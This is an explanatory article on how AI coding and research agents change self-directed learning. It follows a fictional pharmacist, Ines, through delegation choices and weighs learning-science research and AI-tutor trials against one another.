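# Learning on your own with AI coding and research agents: what gets easier and what it costs in understanding

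## What does it mean to learn something yourself when an agent can do the work?

In self-directed learning, the learner rather than a teacher sets the goal, chooses the material and judges the progress. People have taught themselves programming this way for decades, using manuals, video courses and forum answers. Others have learned about a research field by starting with a review article and following its references. Since about 2025 they have also been able to use AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, such as editing files and running code or finding and reading sources, and then returns a result. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary form, answers in conversation and leaves the user to act on the answer.

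Delegation means giving a task, or one step of it, to an AI system. An employer cares mainly whether the work is sound, but a learner also has to ask what she has learned to do, and agents largely take over the steps beginners used to practise on.

### The same request to a chat assistant and to an agent

Imagine that Ines, a hospital pharmacist, wants to learn enough programming to build a small website where colleagues share notes on drug shortages. She also wants to understand the research on how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

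Ines decides to add a like button to each note on the site. She describes the page to a chat assistant, which writes a dozen lines of code and explains them. She then has to find the file where the code belongs, paste it in, start the site, notice that a click does nothing, and copy the error message back into the chat.

With a coding agent, she opens her site's folder and types one sentence. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, has nearly the same request as its example. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should) and returns a version that it rates as working. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six actions for a similar job, fixing failed tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests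 again. It uses each result to choose its next action, and a longer job can take dozens of actions.

Ines writes the request at the start, and at the end she tries the button and writes the next request. In between, she can press a key to stop the agent, type a correction while it works, or restore her files to an earlier state. In "manual" mode the agent asks her before it edits a file or runs a command, and in "plan" mode it proposes changes without making them. Recent versions, however, start in an "auto" mode, in which a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so she may see hardly any of the steps. Anthropic advises users that they don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run. This saves a working programmer typing, but knowing which files and commands to choose is a good part of what Ines set out to learn.

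For her other plan, Ines would use a research agent. As OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains, she describes the report she needs and can name websites or upload files. The system proposes a research plan, which she can change, then searches and reads while she watches, interrupts or does something else. After some minutes she has a structured report with citations, a list of sources and a history of the search. UCCS's help page *What Is Deep Research?* compares a chat assistant to a colleague who answers a quick question at his desk, and a research agent to a colleague who spends an afternoon in the library and returns with a written briefing. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the problem for a learner, since the colleague does the reading for her. Yet OpenAI's training page *Deep research* (2025) recommends the tool to people who, like Ines, want to get their bearings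 in an unfamiliar area.

| Step | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to ask for | Ines | Ines | Ines, who can also edit the plan |
| Finding the files or sources that matter | Ines | Agent | Agent, within limits Ines may set |
| Writing the code or the text | Assistant | Agent | Agent |
| Running the code, or reading the sources | Ines | Agent | Agent |
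| Sorting out errors or conflicting sources | Ines, with advice | Agent | Agent |
| Accepting the result | Ines | Ines | Ines |

Real products can fit more than one of these columns. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT gained the ability in August 2026 to finish tasks on websites that require a login while the user is away. And Ines could ask the coding agent only to explain how her page works, then edit it herself. Researchers therefore also distinguish two ways of using a product: automation, where the AI does the work for the person, and augmentation, where it explains and helps while the person does the work.

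### How far people have moved from conversation to delegation

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 31% of developers worked with agents in its 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Most people who use AI in private do not use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI employees and contractors, analysed the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but fewer than 1% of the people active on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% on business accounts and almost everyone inside OpenAI.

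Codex produced 16.5% of the text that personal accounts got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for business accounts and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. The study measures text in tokens, the small units in which models read and write. A tiny group of Codex users therefore accounts for about a sixth of the output on personal accounts.

The tasks have also become longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal Codex users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated those times from the text of the requests, so the trend is more reliable than the exact hours. Most of the tasks were production work, such as writing, repairing and checking code. By contrast, earlier research on ChatGPT cited by Johnston and colleagues found that users were seeking information or advice in nearly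 half of all prompts.

The choice of tool seems to strongly affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* compared how people produced blog posts and articles in different Claude products. The median conversation had 13 rounds of exchange in the chat product and Cowork, which the report groups together, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar. Within chat, people have hardly shifted towards delegation. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* recorded a slight rise in augmentation use, which the trade site PPC Land gives as 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. People are delegating more, largely because they have moved to products built for it.

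People who delegate work to an agent still make some of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

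That is a lot to read, and understanding work you did not do starts with reading it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even employees in non-technical jobs there would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Supervision has become a skill of its own. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 developers directing agents on their own projects and divided the work into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the instructions and other material that the agent reuses. "Teach" here means instructing the machine, a term taken from an older scheme for supervising autopilots and industrial robots. The study admitted only people with at least three years of experience, so that they could judge critically what the agents produced. Ines would have to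 supervise agents without that experience.

Few of these figures describe people like her. Johnston and colleagues' classifier put about 7% of personal Codex users under education or academic work and roughly 1% under self-learning. The closest evidence on learners comes from Claude conversations about coursework, which ended in a document or report about as often (21%) as in an explanation (20%). Professionals do seem to sense a tension between using agents and learning. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users, and 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

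### What school checks and a person alone does not

A school provides several things that Ines has to do without. A teacher puts the material in order and notices when a pupil nods along without following. Someone else writes the exam, so the pupil cannot skew it towards what she already knows, and the person who grades it has no reason to flatter her.

Ines can judge what she has learned by her own projects, which until recently gave a rough check. Someone who had built a website from tutorials had probably understood some of it, because otherwise the site would not run, though some people got theirs running by copying code from forums. With an agent, Ines can get a working site without understanding it, and a self-directed learner may have no other test.

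"Progress" can mean four different things, and it helps to keep them apart. Ines has finished a task when the like button works. She understands that work when she can explain why the site stores the count in a database and predict what happens if two colleagues click at the same moment. She has acquired a skill when she can build something different without help, such as a form for reporting a new shortage. Researchers call this transfer, which means using what one has learned on a problem unlike those one practised. She remembers the skill if she can still use it this way in three months, which researchers call retention.

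The same distinctions apply to her reading. She can have a good report on antibiotic resistance without being able to explain why two of the studies in it disagree. She may be able to explain it because the report told her about a flaw in one of them, but still miss the same flaw in a new paper. Or she may be able to spot the flaw in a new paper this week but not next spring.

Usage data mainly measure whether a task was finished. Anthropic counts a coding session as a "verified success" when a classifier judges that the user got what they wanted and the session record contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. In its June survey of some 9,700 users, 68% reported learning more with AI, and those who delegated most reported this about as often as everyone else. This is mildly encouraging, but the answers don't distinguish between the four outcomes, and Anthropic concedes that skills can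 erode while people report learning.

### Reading a test score

Suppose three colleagues take a test of 20 small programming problems. Ines has built a website by handing every task to an agent. Marta has built a similar one by writing the code herself and asking a chat assistant about whatever she didn't understand. Peter has never programmed. All three may use a coding agent on the test, and Ines scores 18, Marta 19 and Peter 18. The next day they take a similar test without AI, and Ines scores 6, Marta 13 and Peter 1.

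These numbers are made up, so they are no evidence that Marta's way is better. The example could just as easily give Ines 13 and Marta 6. The scores with the agent would still be 18, 19 and 18. They cannot measure learning because they would be the same whether or not delegation teaches. Peter's 18 mostly reflects how good the agent is.

Assisted performance is the quality or speed of work people do while AI is available. The usual measure of what they have learned is an unaided test, which they take without AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT improved students' assignments in a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 students, which is a finding about assisted performance.

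In practice, assisted scores depend somewhat on the person. In Anthropic's coding sessions, users whom a classifier rated as novices reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for those it rated intermediate or higher. The classifier inferred expertise partly from how precisely people phrased their requests, so the measure is rough. But the gap suggests that an assisted score combines the user's knowledge and the agent's ability in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone. An unaided test, however, does not show how well Ines would do at a job where the agent is always available.

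Studies of learning use different tests, so researchers often report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. The calculation is a single division:

effect = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If one group averages 66 points on an unaided test, the other averages 60, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, the effect is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 66% of the other group. That figure would be about 58% at 0.2 SD and about 79% at 0.8 SD. Many people in the lower-scoring group still outscore many in the higher-scoring one. A minus sign means the group with the tool did worse.

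The size of a gap in SD depends on how much scores vary. The same 6-point gap would be 0.2 SD if the SD were 30 points and 1.0 SD if it were 6. In Anthropic's June survey, after allowing for occupation, women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points below men's (0.24 SD), and their share of automation use was 7.3 points lower (0.33 SD). The gap in points is only a little larger for automation use, but people vary less on that measure, which makes the gap in SD larger still.

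Converting results to standard deviations (SD) puts different tests on one scale, but it doesn't mean they measure the same thing. For example, an AI tool could raise scores by 0.4 SD on an assignment that students do with its help and lower them by 0.4 SD on an unaided test a month later. To interpret an effect in SD, the reader needs to know whether people could use AI during the test and how long after practice they took it.

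## Which kinds of effort build understanding, and which are wasted?

The delay before a test can change which study method looks better. Psychologists found this decades before AI agents existed, in experiments with word lists, short texts and school mathematics, and some concluded that learners should make their practice harder. Others found that beginners learn more when somebody does part of the work for them. An agent can do nearly all of it, so it matters to Ines which of these findings apply to her.

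### Producing and recalling

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. In the last of their five experiments, students worked through 66 rhyming pairs such as "save" and "cave". For half of the pairs, they read both words aloud. For the other half, they saw only the first word and the first letter of the second, such as "save" and "c", and had to supply the rhyme. Almost everyone supplied the intended word, so the comparison was fair. Twelve of the students then saw the first word of each pair and had to write down the second. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

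The gain is modest, and Hirshman and Bjork (1988) later found evidence that the effect looks larger than it is when the same person does both tasks, as happened here. But Slamecka and Graf also found it with separate groups. The bigger problem for Ines is that the students already knew the word "cave". Slamecka and Graf suggested that producing it might just be a way of retrieving it from memory, and Ines can't retrieve code she has never learned. Researchers have since found the effect with trivia questions and mathematical problems too, although Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) note that it can shrink or vanish, as it did in some arithmetic experiments.

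Recalling a text has a similar benefit, but it depends on the delay before the final test. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. The table gives the share of each passage's ideas that students recalled on the final test.

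| Final test after | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In the first experiment, rereading led to better recall after five minutes, but not later. In a second experiment, one group read a passage about 14 times over four sessions. Another group read it three or four times in a single session and then tried to recall it three times. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40% of the passage and the other group 61%, although the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it.

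Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain such reversals by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and it determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory connects with other knowledge, and it slows forgetting. Repetition raises retrieval strength quickly, but in their theory people gain little storage strength from going over what they already have in mind, and more from recalling something they have begun to forget. What people learn through practice that feels slow and patchy can therefore last longer. Bjork and Bjork call the obstacles that have this effect "desirable difficulties".

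Mixing different types of exercise is one kind of effort that builds understanding. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught students formulas for the volumes of unfamiliar solids and gave them practice problems that were either sorted by type or shuffled. The students with sorted problems did much better during practice (Glessmer, 2015). A week later, they solved 20% of new problems, while the students with shuffled problems solved 63%. Students who get sorted problems always know which formula to use, so they never practise choosing one.

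Bjork and Bjork stress that difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge to overcome it. *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016) applies this condition to generating answers, where learners gain nothing from the difficulty without enough prior knowledge and cues to succeed. The case for making Ines write her own code is therefore weakest in her first few weeks.

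### Why beginners often learn more from a finished solution

In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of learning algebra. Some students solved one problem after another. Others studied worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step, and solved a similar problem after each. According to notes on the paper by the researcher Andy Matuschak, both groups had the same study time, but the students with worked examples later solved problems of the same kind in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors. Their advantage disappeared on problems that differed even modestly from those they had studied.

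Sweller's explanation grew into cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little room left to notice what kind of problem she is solving, which an experienced person recognizes immediately. On this view, much hard effort is extraneous load, meaning effort that teaches nothing.

Badly designed help can also cause wasted effort. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, describe geometry lessons in which worked examples stopped helping because students had to match a written explanation to a separate diagram. When the researchers wrote the explanation into the diagram, the examples helped again. Copying code and error messages between a chat window and an editor, which an agent makes unnecessary, is probably wasted effort of the same kind.

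Students also differ in how much they learn from an example. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues watched physics beginners study worked solutions. Some students stopped at steps the text did not justify and worked out a reason themselves, and they solved more problems afterwards, a pattern called the self-explanation effect. Alexander Renkl later found that most students went through examples passively or superficially. Solving a similar problem right after each example also helps. In an experiment with the programming language LISP, which Atkinson and colleagues describe, one group got six examples, each followed by a similar problem, while another got all six examples and then all six problems. The first group was faster and more accurate on new problems of the same kind.

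The agent gives Ines code that solves her problem, without the steps that led to it. It explains the reasons only if she asks, and she doesn't have to solve a similar problem next.

Psychologists disagree about how much recall helps people learn complex material. Tamara van Gog and Sweller argued in 2015 that its benefits shrink or even disappear as the material becomes more complex. According to Matuschak's *Worked example effect*, Jeffrey Karpicke disputes their reading of the worked-example experiments.

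There is less dispute that worked examples lose their advantage as a learner improves. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues showed this in 2001 with apprentices who were learning to write programs for relay circuits. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but after further training they learned more from solving problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Learners who already know the material still have to read the explanation and reconcile it with what they know, which takes attention they could use for practice.

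The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of the particular task, which has little to do with professional standing. Ines is fairly advanced in pharmacology but a beginner at websites. An explanation of what a database does may help her learn faster, but a long introduction to antibiotics would only delay her.

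### Does it help to fail first?

Worked examples put the explanation before the attempt. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, reversed the order and called the result "productive failure". In two experiments he published in 2014, some ninth-graders had a lesson on the standard deviation and then solved problems. Others first tried to invent their own measure of how consistently athletes had performed, mostly failed, and then had the lesson. Both groups learned to do the calculation, but the students who tried first understood the concept better and did better on unfamiliar problems.

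In a 2021 meta-analysis, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who worked on problems before instruction did better than those who had instruction first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. The advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. The results favoured instruction first for pupils in grades two to five, and for general skills not tied to a subject.

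Advocates of direct instruction have long objected to this kind of teaching. Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006 that searching for solutions occupies a beginner's working memory without teaching her much. Cindy Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied that good inquiry teaching includes a lot of guidance. Kapur's method does too, since his students always get the explanation in the end. In his view, the failed attempt prepares them for it by showing them where their ideas fail.

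In 2020 three of the critics, Greg Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, taught pupils aged about ten how energy-efficient different light bulbs are, and found that those who had the explanation first did better. Sinha and Kapur's own results also favoured instruction first for pupils of that age, so the evidence conflicts less than the debate suggests. Neither camp recommends struggling with a problem, giving up and never finding out the answer, which often happens to people who learn alone.

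### How much help, and what the learner does with it

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who build tutoring software, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of when a tutor should give help and when to withhold it. Giving a student the answer saves her time and confusion but removes the chance to work it out, while withholding it may prompt her to think or leave her stuck with a wrong idea. They treated the right balance as an open research problem.

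Cognitive Tutors are programs for practising subjects such as mathematics that check each step and offer hints on request. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues added worked examples to such a program and removed the solved steps over time. Students with the examples became about as skilled as those without them, in less time. So extra help at the start can save time even for students who already have a good tutor, provided the help is gradually withdrawn.

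How students use an explanation matters as well as how much help they get. In 2014, Chi and Ruth Wylie ranked four ways of engaging with material and predicted that people learn more with each step up. Ines would be passive if she only read the agent's code, and active if she did something with it, such as typing it out or marking the important lines. She would be constructive if she produced something the material does not contain, such as her own account of why each part is there. The highest level is interactive, where two people do this together and build on each other's contributions.

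A long conversation with an AI system isn't necessarily interactive. If the assistant supplies all the reasoning and Ines only answers "OK, what next?", she is reading. The ranking also doesn't settle the assistance dilemma. If Ines doesn't yet know what a server is, she can't explain much about how hers works, and would do better to read an explanation first.

### Three hours on a failing program

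These findings support a rough test. Effort is productive when Ines spends it on something she wants to be able to do or explain later, when she knows enough to make progress, and when she eventually learns the right answer. The last condition matters mainly when she fails. Roediger and Karpicke's students gained from recall without feedback, but they could already recall about 70% of the passage. The test is inferred from experiments on quite different material, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

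Suppose Ines writes the form for reporting a new drug shortage herself, and it takes her three hours to get it working.

In the first hour the program won't start because two components it relies on need different versions of a third. She installs one version after another until the error message goes away.

In the second hour the site runs, but the reports she submits do not appear in the list. She prints the contents of one report at each stage and sees that it reaches the server but never arrives in the database. Her code is missing the instruction to save it. She adds the instruction, and the report appears.

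In the third hour the list on the page is still empty, although the database now holds the reports. She is tired and changes lines more or less at random, reloading the page each time. Eventually the list fills up, but she doesn't know which change fixed it.

| | Goal: understand how a site stores and shows information | Goal: run and maintain her own projects | Goal: give colleagues a working form |
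|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1: clashing versions | Wasted | Productive, if she finds out why the versions clashed | Necessary, but an agent could do it |
| Hour 2: following one report | Productive | Productive | Necessary, but an agent could do it |
| Hour 3: random changes | On the right subject, but wasted | Wasted | It worked, so good enough |

With the first goal, Ines could hand the version problem to an agent and lose nothing she cares about. If she handed over the second hour's work, she would miss the best lesson of the evening. Effort on the right subject can still be wasted, as it was in the third hour. She could learn something from that hour by comparing the old and new code and finding out why the fix worked, which would bring the evening closer to Kapur's design.

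Which effort builds understanding also depends on what Ines already knows. If she had never heard that a form sends its contents to a server, she would not have known where to look, and her second hour would have been as aimless as her third. In that case, a worked example of the path from form to database would have taught her more. After she has built five such forms, the same search will be routine and she can delegate it.

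Ines has to decide whether a problem is worth her effort while she is still working on it. To a beginner, a message about clashing versions looks much like one about a missing report, and she may learn which one mattered to her goal only after solving both. A teacher would have told her to skip the version problem.

### Agentivism

*Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) proposes a theory of learning for people who can delegate much of their work to AI. Under this theory, a person learns with AI if she delegates selectively, checks the results, and reworks them into knowledge she can later use with less help. She doesn't always have to delegate as little as possible.

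They describe this as four linked mechanisms. The first, delegated agency, concerns who does what. Ines can let the agent write the code for the form, but she should decide herself what the form must do and what would count as a good solution. The second is "epistemic monitoring and verification", in which she tests whether the code is correct and fits her purpose, and treats this as part of the learning. The third is "reconstructive internalization", in which she works out why the solution is right and when it would fail, until she could adapt it or reproduce its logic. The fourth is transfer under reduced support, in which she applies what she has learned with less help from the agent.

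Yan and Gašević derive six testable propositions from these mechanisms. For example, they predict that learners who substantially rework AI output will remember more than those who lightly edit it. Performance with AI should be a poor predictor of later performance alone, unless the learner has checked and reworked the output. Repeated easy delegation without reworking should gradually make people worse at judging their own competence.

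Much of this is older psychology applied to a new situation. The third mechanism is close to self-explanation, and the separation of assisted performance from learning restates a distinction that Bjork and Bjork already called time-honoured. Yan and Gašević use the fourth mechanism, later performance with less support, as their criterion for whether learning took place, so it cannot also be a mechanism that explains why learning takes place. Studies still need to test whether keeping control of the task, checking and reworking cause that later performance, and how much each contributes.

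Yan and Gašević ran no experiment of their own, and the studies they cite support their theory unevenly. To support the claim that checking improves later transfer, they cite evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice when they have to justify accepting it. Relying less on bad advice is useful, but this evidence doesn't show that people learn more. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet have good measures of the four mechanisms and that most existing studies cover short tasks. They describe the long-term harm from repeated delegation as more plausible than established.

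The first proposition may also fail for beginners. It predicts that people learn more when they frame the problem and set the criteria themselves than when AI gives them a direct answer. The worked-example experiments suggest that a beginner will sometimes learn more from a complete solution, as long as it includes the steps and she then solves a similar problem. Ines, for example, has few criteria to set in her first week. Yan and Gašević grant that productive delegation may differ between novices and experts, but their theory does not yet specify when a learner should move from one way of working to the other.

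## What do agents make easier for someone learning alone?

Ines can get stuck for reasons that have little to do with how hard programming is, such as software that won't install or a question she has nobody to ask. On a course, a teacher would solve such problems so that the students could get to the subject. An agent can now do much of this for her, though it may also take over parts of the subject she is trying to learn.

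### Five obstacles

Until recently, Ines would have posted her question on a forum and waited, perhaps for days, for a reply. An agent replies within moments, and because it can open her files, she doesn't have to describe her site first. She would have learned nothing from the wait, but she might have learned something by describing the problem. To get a useful answer on a forum, she would have had to cut her program down to the few lines that fail and explain what she expected them to do. People often find the fault while doing this. With an agent, she can skip this step and just type "the list is empty, fix it".

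Installing software is mostly wasted effort, and Ines can hand it over to an agent. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a course that a coding agent runs on the learner's own computer. Before the first lesson, the agent identifies the operating system, installs the tools the learner needs and sets up a project. First-time users can choose to build a personal website, which needs no extra tools. Either way, they avoid the kind of version conflicts that Ines spent an hour on with her form. She loses something by handing over the installation only if she wants to maintain the site herself later.

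People who study alone can also repeat a mistake for weeks because nobody points it out. An agent can run Ines's code, try awkward inputs and report what fails. Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues describe a more restrained assistant, LeetCoach, in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* A learner tells LeetCoach that a program works for one list of numbers but fails for another that contains a negative number. LeetCoach asks whether the sums account for negative numbers and leaves the repair to the learner. Without instructions to hold back, a coding agent would usually go on to repair the program itself, doing the kind of work from which Ines learned most on her form.

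The agent's feedback on her reading is harder to trust. She can check code by running tests, but if she explains antibiotic resistance in her own words and asks the agent whether she is right, she has no similar way to check its answer.

Beginners also find it hard to decide what to study next, because they don't yet have an overview of the subject. Naboulsi's course solves this with ten modules in a fixed order, each building on the earlier ones. The best evidence that the order matters comes from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, which The Hechinger Report covered. University of Pennsylvania researchers gave some students practice problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm chose problems of suitable difficulty for the others, based partly on their conversations with a chatbot. The second group practised for longer and scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken without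 AI. Ines would learn little programming by comparing tutorials, so she can leave this choice to an agent at first. But once the course ends, she will need to recognise what she can't yet do, and she won't practise that if the agent always picks the next exercise.

The last obstacle is a project too large to begin. Ines's website needs pages, a database, a login and a server, and she may have no idea which to build first. An agent can propose a series of small steps or build a first version. This is where its help most clearly removes productive effort, because splitting a large problem into parts is a central skill in programming. Tran-Le and colleagues list it among the skills novices may fail to develop if they depend on AI. The help may still be worthwhile in her first weeks, because a small working site can serve as a worked example if she reads it. Naboulsi built pauses into his course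 because an AI instructor can produce more text in one reply than a learner can take in. An agent that builds the whole site at once can likewise produce more code than she can take in.

### Easier to start, to finish or to learn

Removing these obstacles mainly makes it easier to start. That matters because Ines learns nothing from a project she never begins, but researchers have hardly tested whether AI gets more people to start, since most of their trials enrol people who are already taking a course.

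The closest evidence is about how many people use a tool once they have it. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reports on Goblins, a website for practising maths with an AI tutor that an Arizona school district introduced to 6,000 middle schoolers. Half of them solved at least two problems a week. Barshay cites a rule of thumb that, with most educational software, only about 5% of students use it as directed. However, teachers assigned the Goblins problems, and only 6% of students spent half an hour a week on the site.

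A chatbot tailored to the curriculum can help more students finish a module while only slightly improving their test scores. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) report a randomised trial with 2,440 secondary students. Students assigned to a tailored chatbot were 9.7 percentage points more likely to complete the module, while a generic chatbot lowered completion by 5.0 points. Offering the tailored chatbot raised scores on an immediate test by 0.06 SD.

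Learning becomes easier if Ines can do more on her own after the same amount of study, or just as much after less study. Most of the remaining trials address this, although several tested students only right after the lesson.

### AI tutors compared with ordinary teaching

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a study of 194 physics students that Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and published in 2025. In the first week, half the students attended class while the others studied the same topic at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped for a second lesson the following week. The class was a demanding comparison, because students there solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Both groups started from the same level, but students averaged 4.4 points on the test after a lesson with the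 tutor and 3.6 after class, and their gain with the tutor was about double.

The tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin's team gave it the correct solutions and told it to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. The team also scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. The tests came at the end of each lesson, so they didn't measure retention. The trial also had no third group that did the same exercises at home without AI, so some of the gain may come from studying at one's own pace, which Ines can do with a good textbook.

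In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam and were paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read on their own before they could use an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor from the beginning. This is probably the trial closest to what Ines does in the evenings. On average, students with access to the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the book. Surprisingly, students who could use the tutor from the beginning scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. Making people struggle with a text before they can ask about it doesn't always seem to help them.

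Another trial, covered in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, tested whether 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 could apply what they had learned to new material. Researchers from Google and Eedi Labs, an education company, had an AI system draft the tutor's chat messages for one group, and a human tutor approved or edited each one. Pupils with the supervised AI solved 66% of problems on later topics, against 61% with human tutors alone and 56% with prewritten hints. Ines has nobody to check the AI's messages before she reads them. Other trials show no benefit. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in performance, interest or confidence in an introductory university marketing course.

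The largest university trial found that students did worse with an AI study assistant. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add the assistant to their course sites in autumn 2025. The courses had 2,379 students. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence for that figure is weaker. Students with access also participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

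In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), the assistant answered students directly by default. It also had a tutor setting that guided them towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of term. In about 74% of requests, students asked for information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1% they asked for feedback on their own work.

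Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant caused the losses, because only about 15% of the students who had it used it, and about 40% of those used it once. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 0.37 ÷ 0.15 = 2.5 SD each, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which isn't credible. The assistant could have affected the others too, for example if instructors who had it changed how they taught. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also produce much of the difference. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider launch on hold.

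The Maryland result therefore suggests that students largely ignore a tutor that isn't built into the course, and is poor evidence that AI tutoring damages learning. In the Goblins study, pupils who used the site regularly scored 0.11 SD higher in maths than similar pupils who didn't, but as Barshay notes, they may have been more motivated.

### What workers kept when the AI was down

The best-known evidence that people learn from AI while working comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of customer support workers who answered customers by chat. An AI system suggested replies, and the workers adopted about 38% of them. After two months, new workers with the system solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve because the workers were still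 using the system and could have sped up just by following its suggestions.

The system sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which provided something close to a test of how workers performed without it. When it failed a month after workers got access, they handled chats hardly faster than before they had it, but when it failed after three months, they were faster. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept this gain. Those who often ignored the suggestions were no faster during a failure, even after months of access.

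The evidence is weaker than it first looks. The estimates are noisy and cover only the length of the chats, because there were no data on whether each customer's problem was solved. Chats also shortened more when the system failed (by 15 to 25%) than when it worked (10 to 15%). Losing the suggestions should not make people faster, so the chats in those hours were probably easier or otherwise different. Workers also decided how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been quicker learners anyway. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba, customer-service workers also became faster with AI, but the researchers left its long-run effect on skills to future work.

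If the gain is real, it is unclear why these workers learned from ready-made answers when others don't. High-school students in Turkey, for example, did worse on an exam after practising maths with an unrestricted chatbot. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that it depends on what people have to do with the advice. A support worker revises a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and moves on to the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it is relevant to how Ines might use an agent. If the agent proposes one change at a time and she makes and tries each one, she is roughly in the support worker's position. If it makes and tests ten changes itself, the agent gets the feedback instead of her.

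### Two pilots with coding tools

Naboulsi tested his agent-run course on 27 professional software engineers from one organisation. The course teaches people to use Claude Code, the coding agent that runs it, by having them build a project such as a website or a small tool. The agent gives detailed guidance at first and gradually leaves more to the learner. The engineers rated statements about their own abilities from 1 to 5 before and after the course, and the average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81. It rose most among those new to Claude Code, from 1.61 to 2.79.

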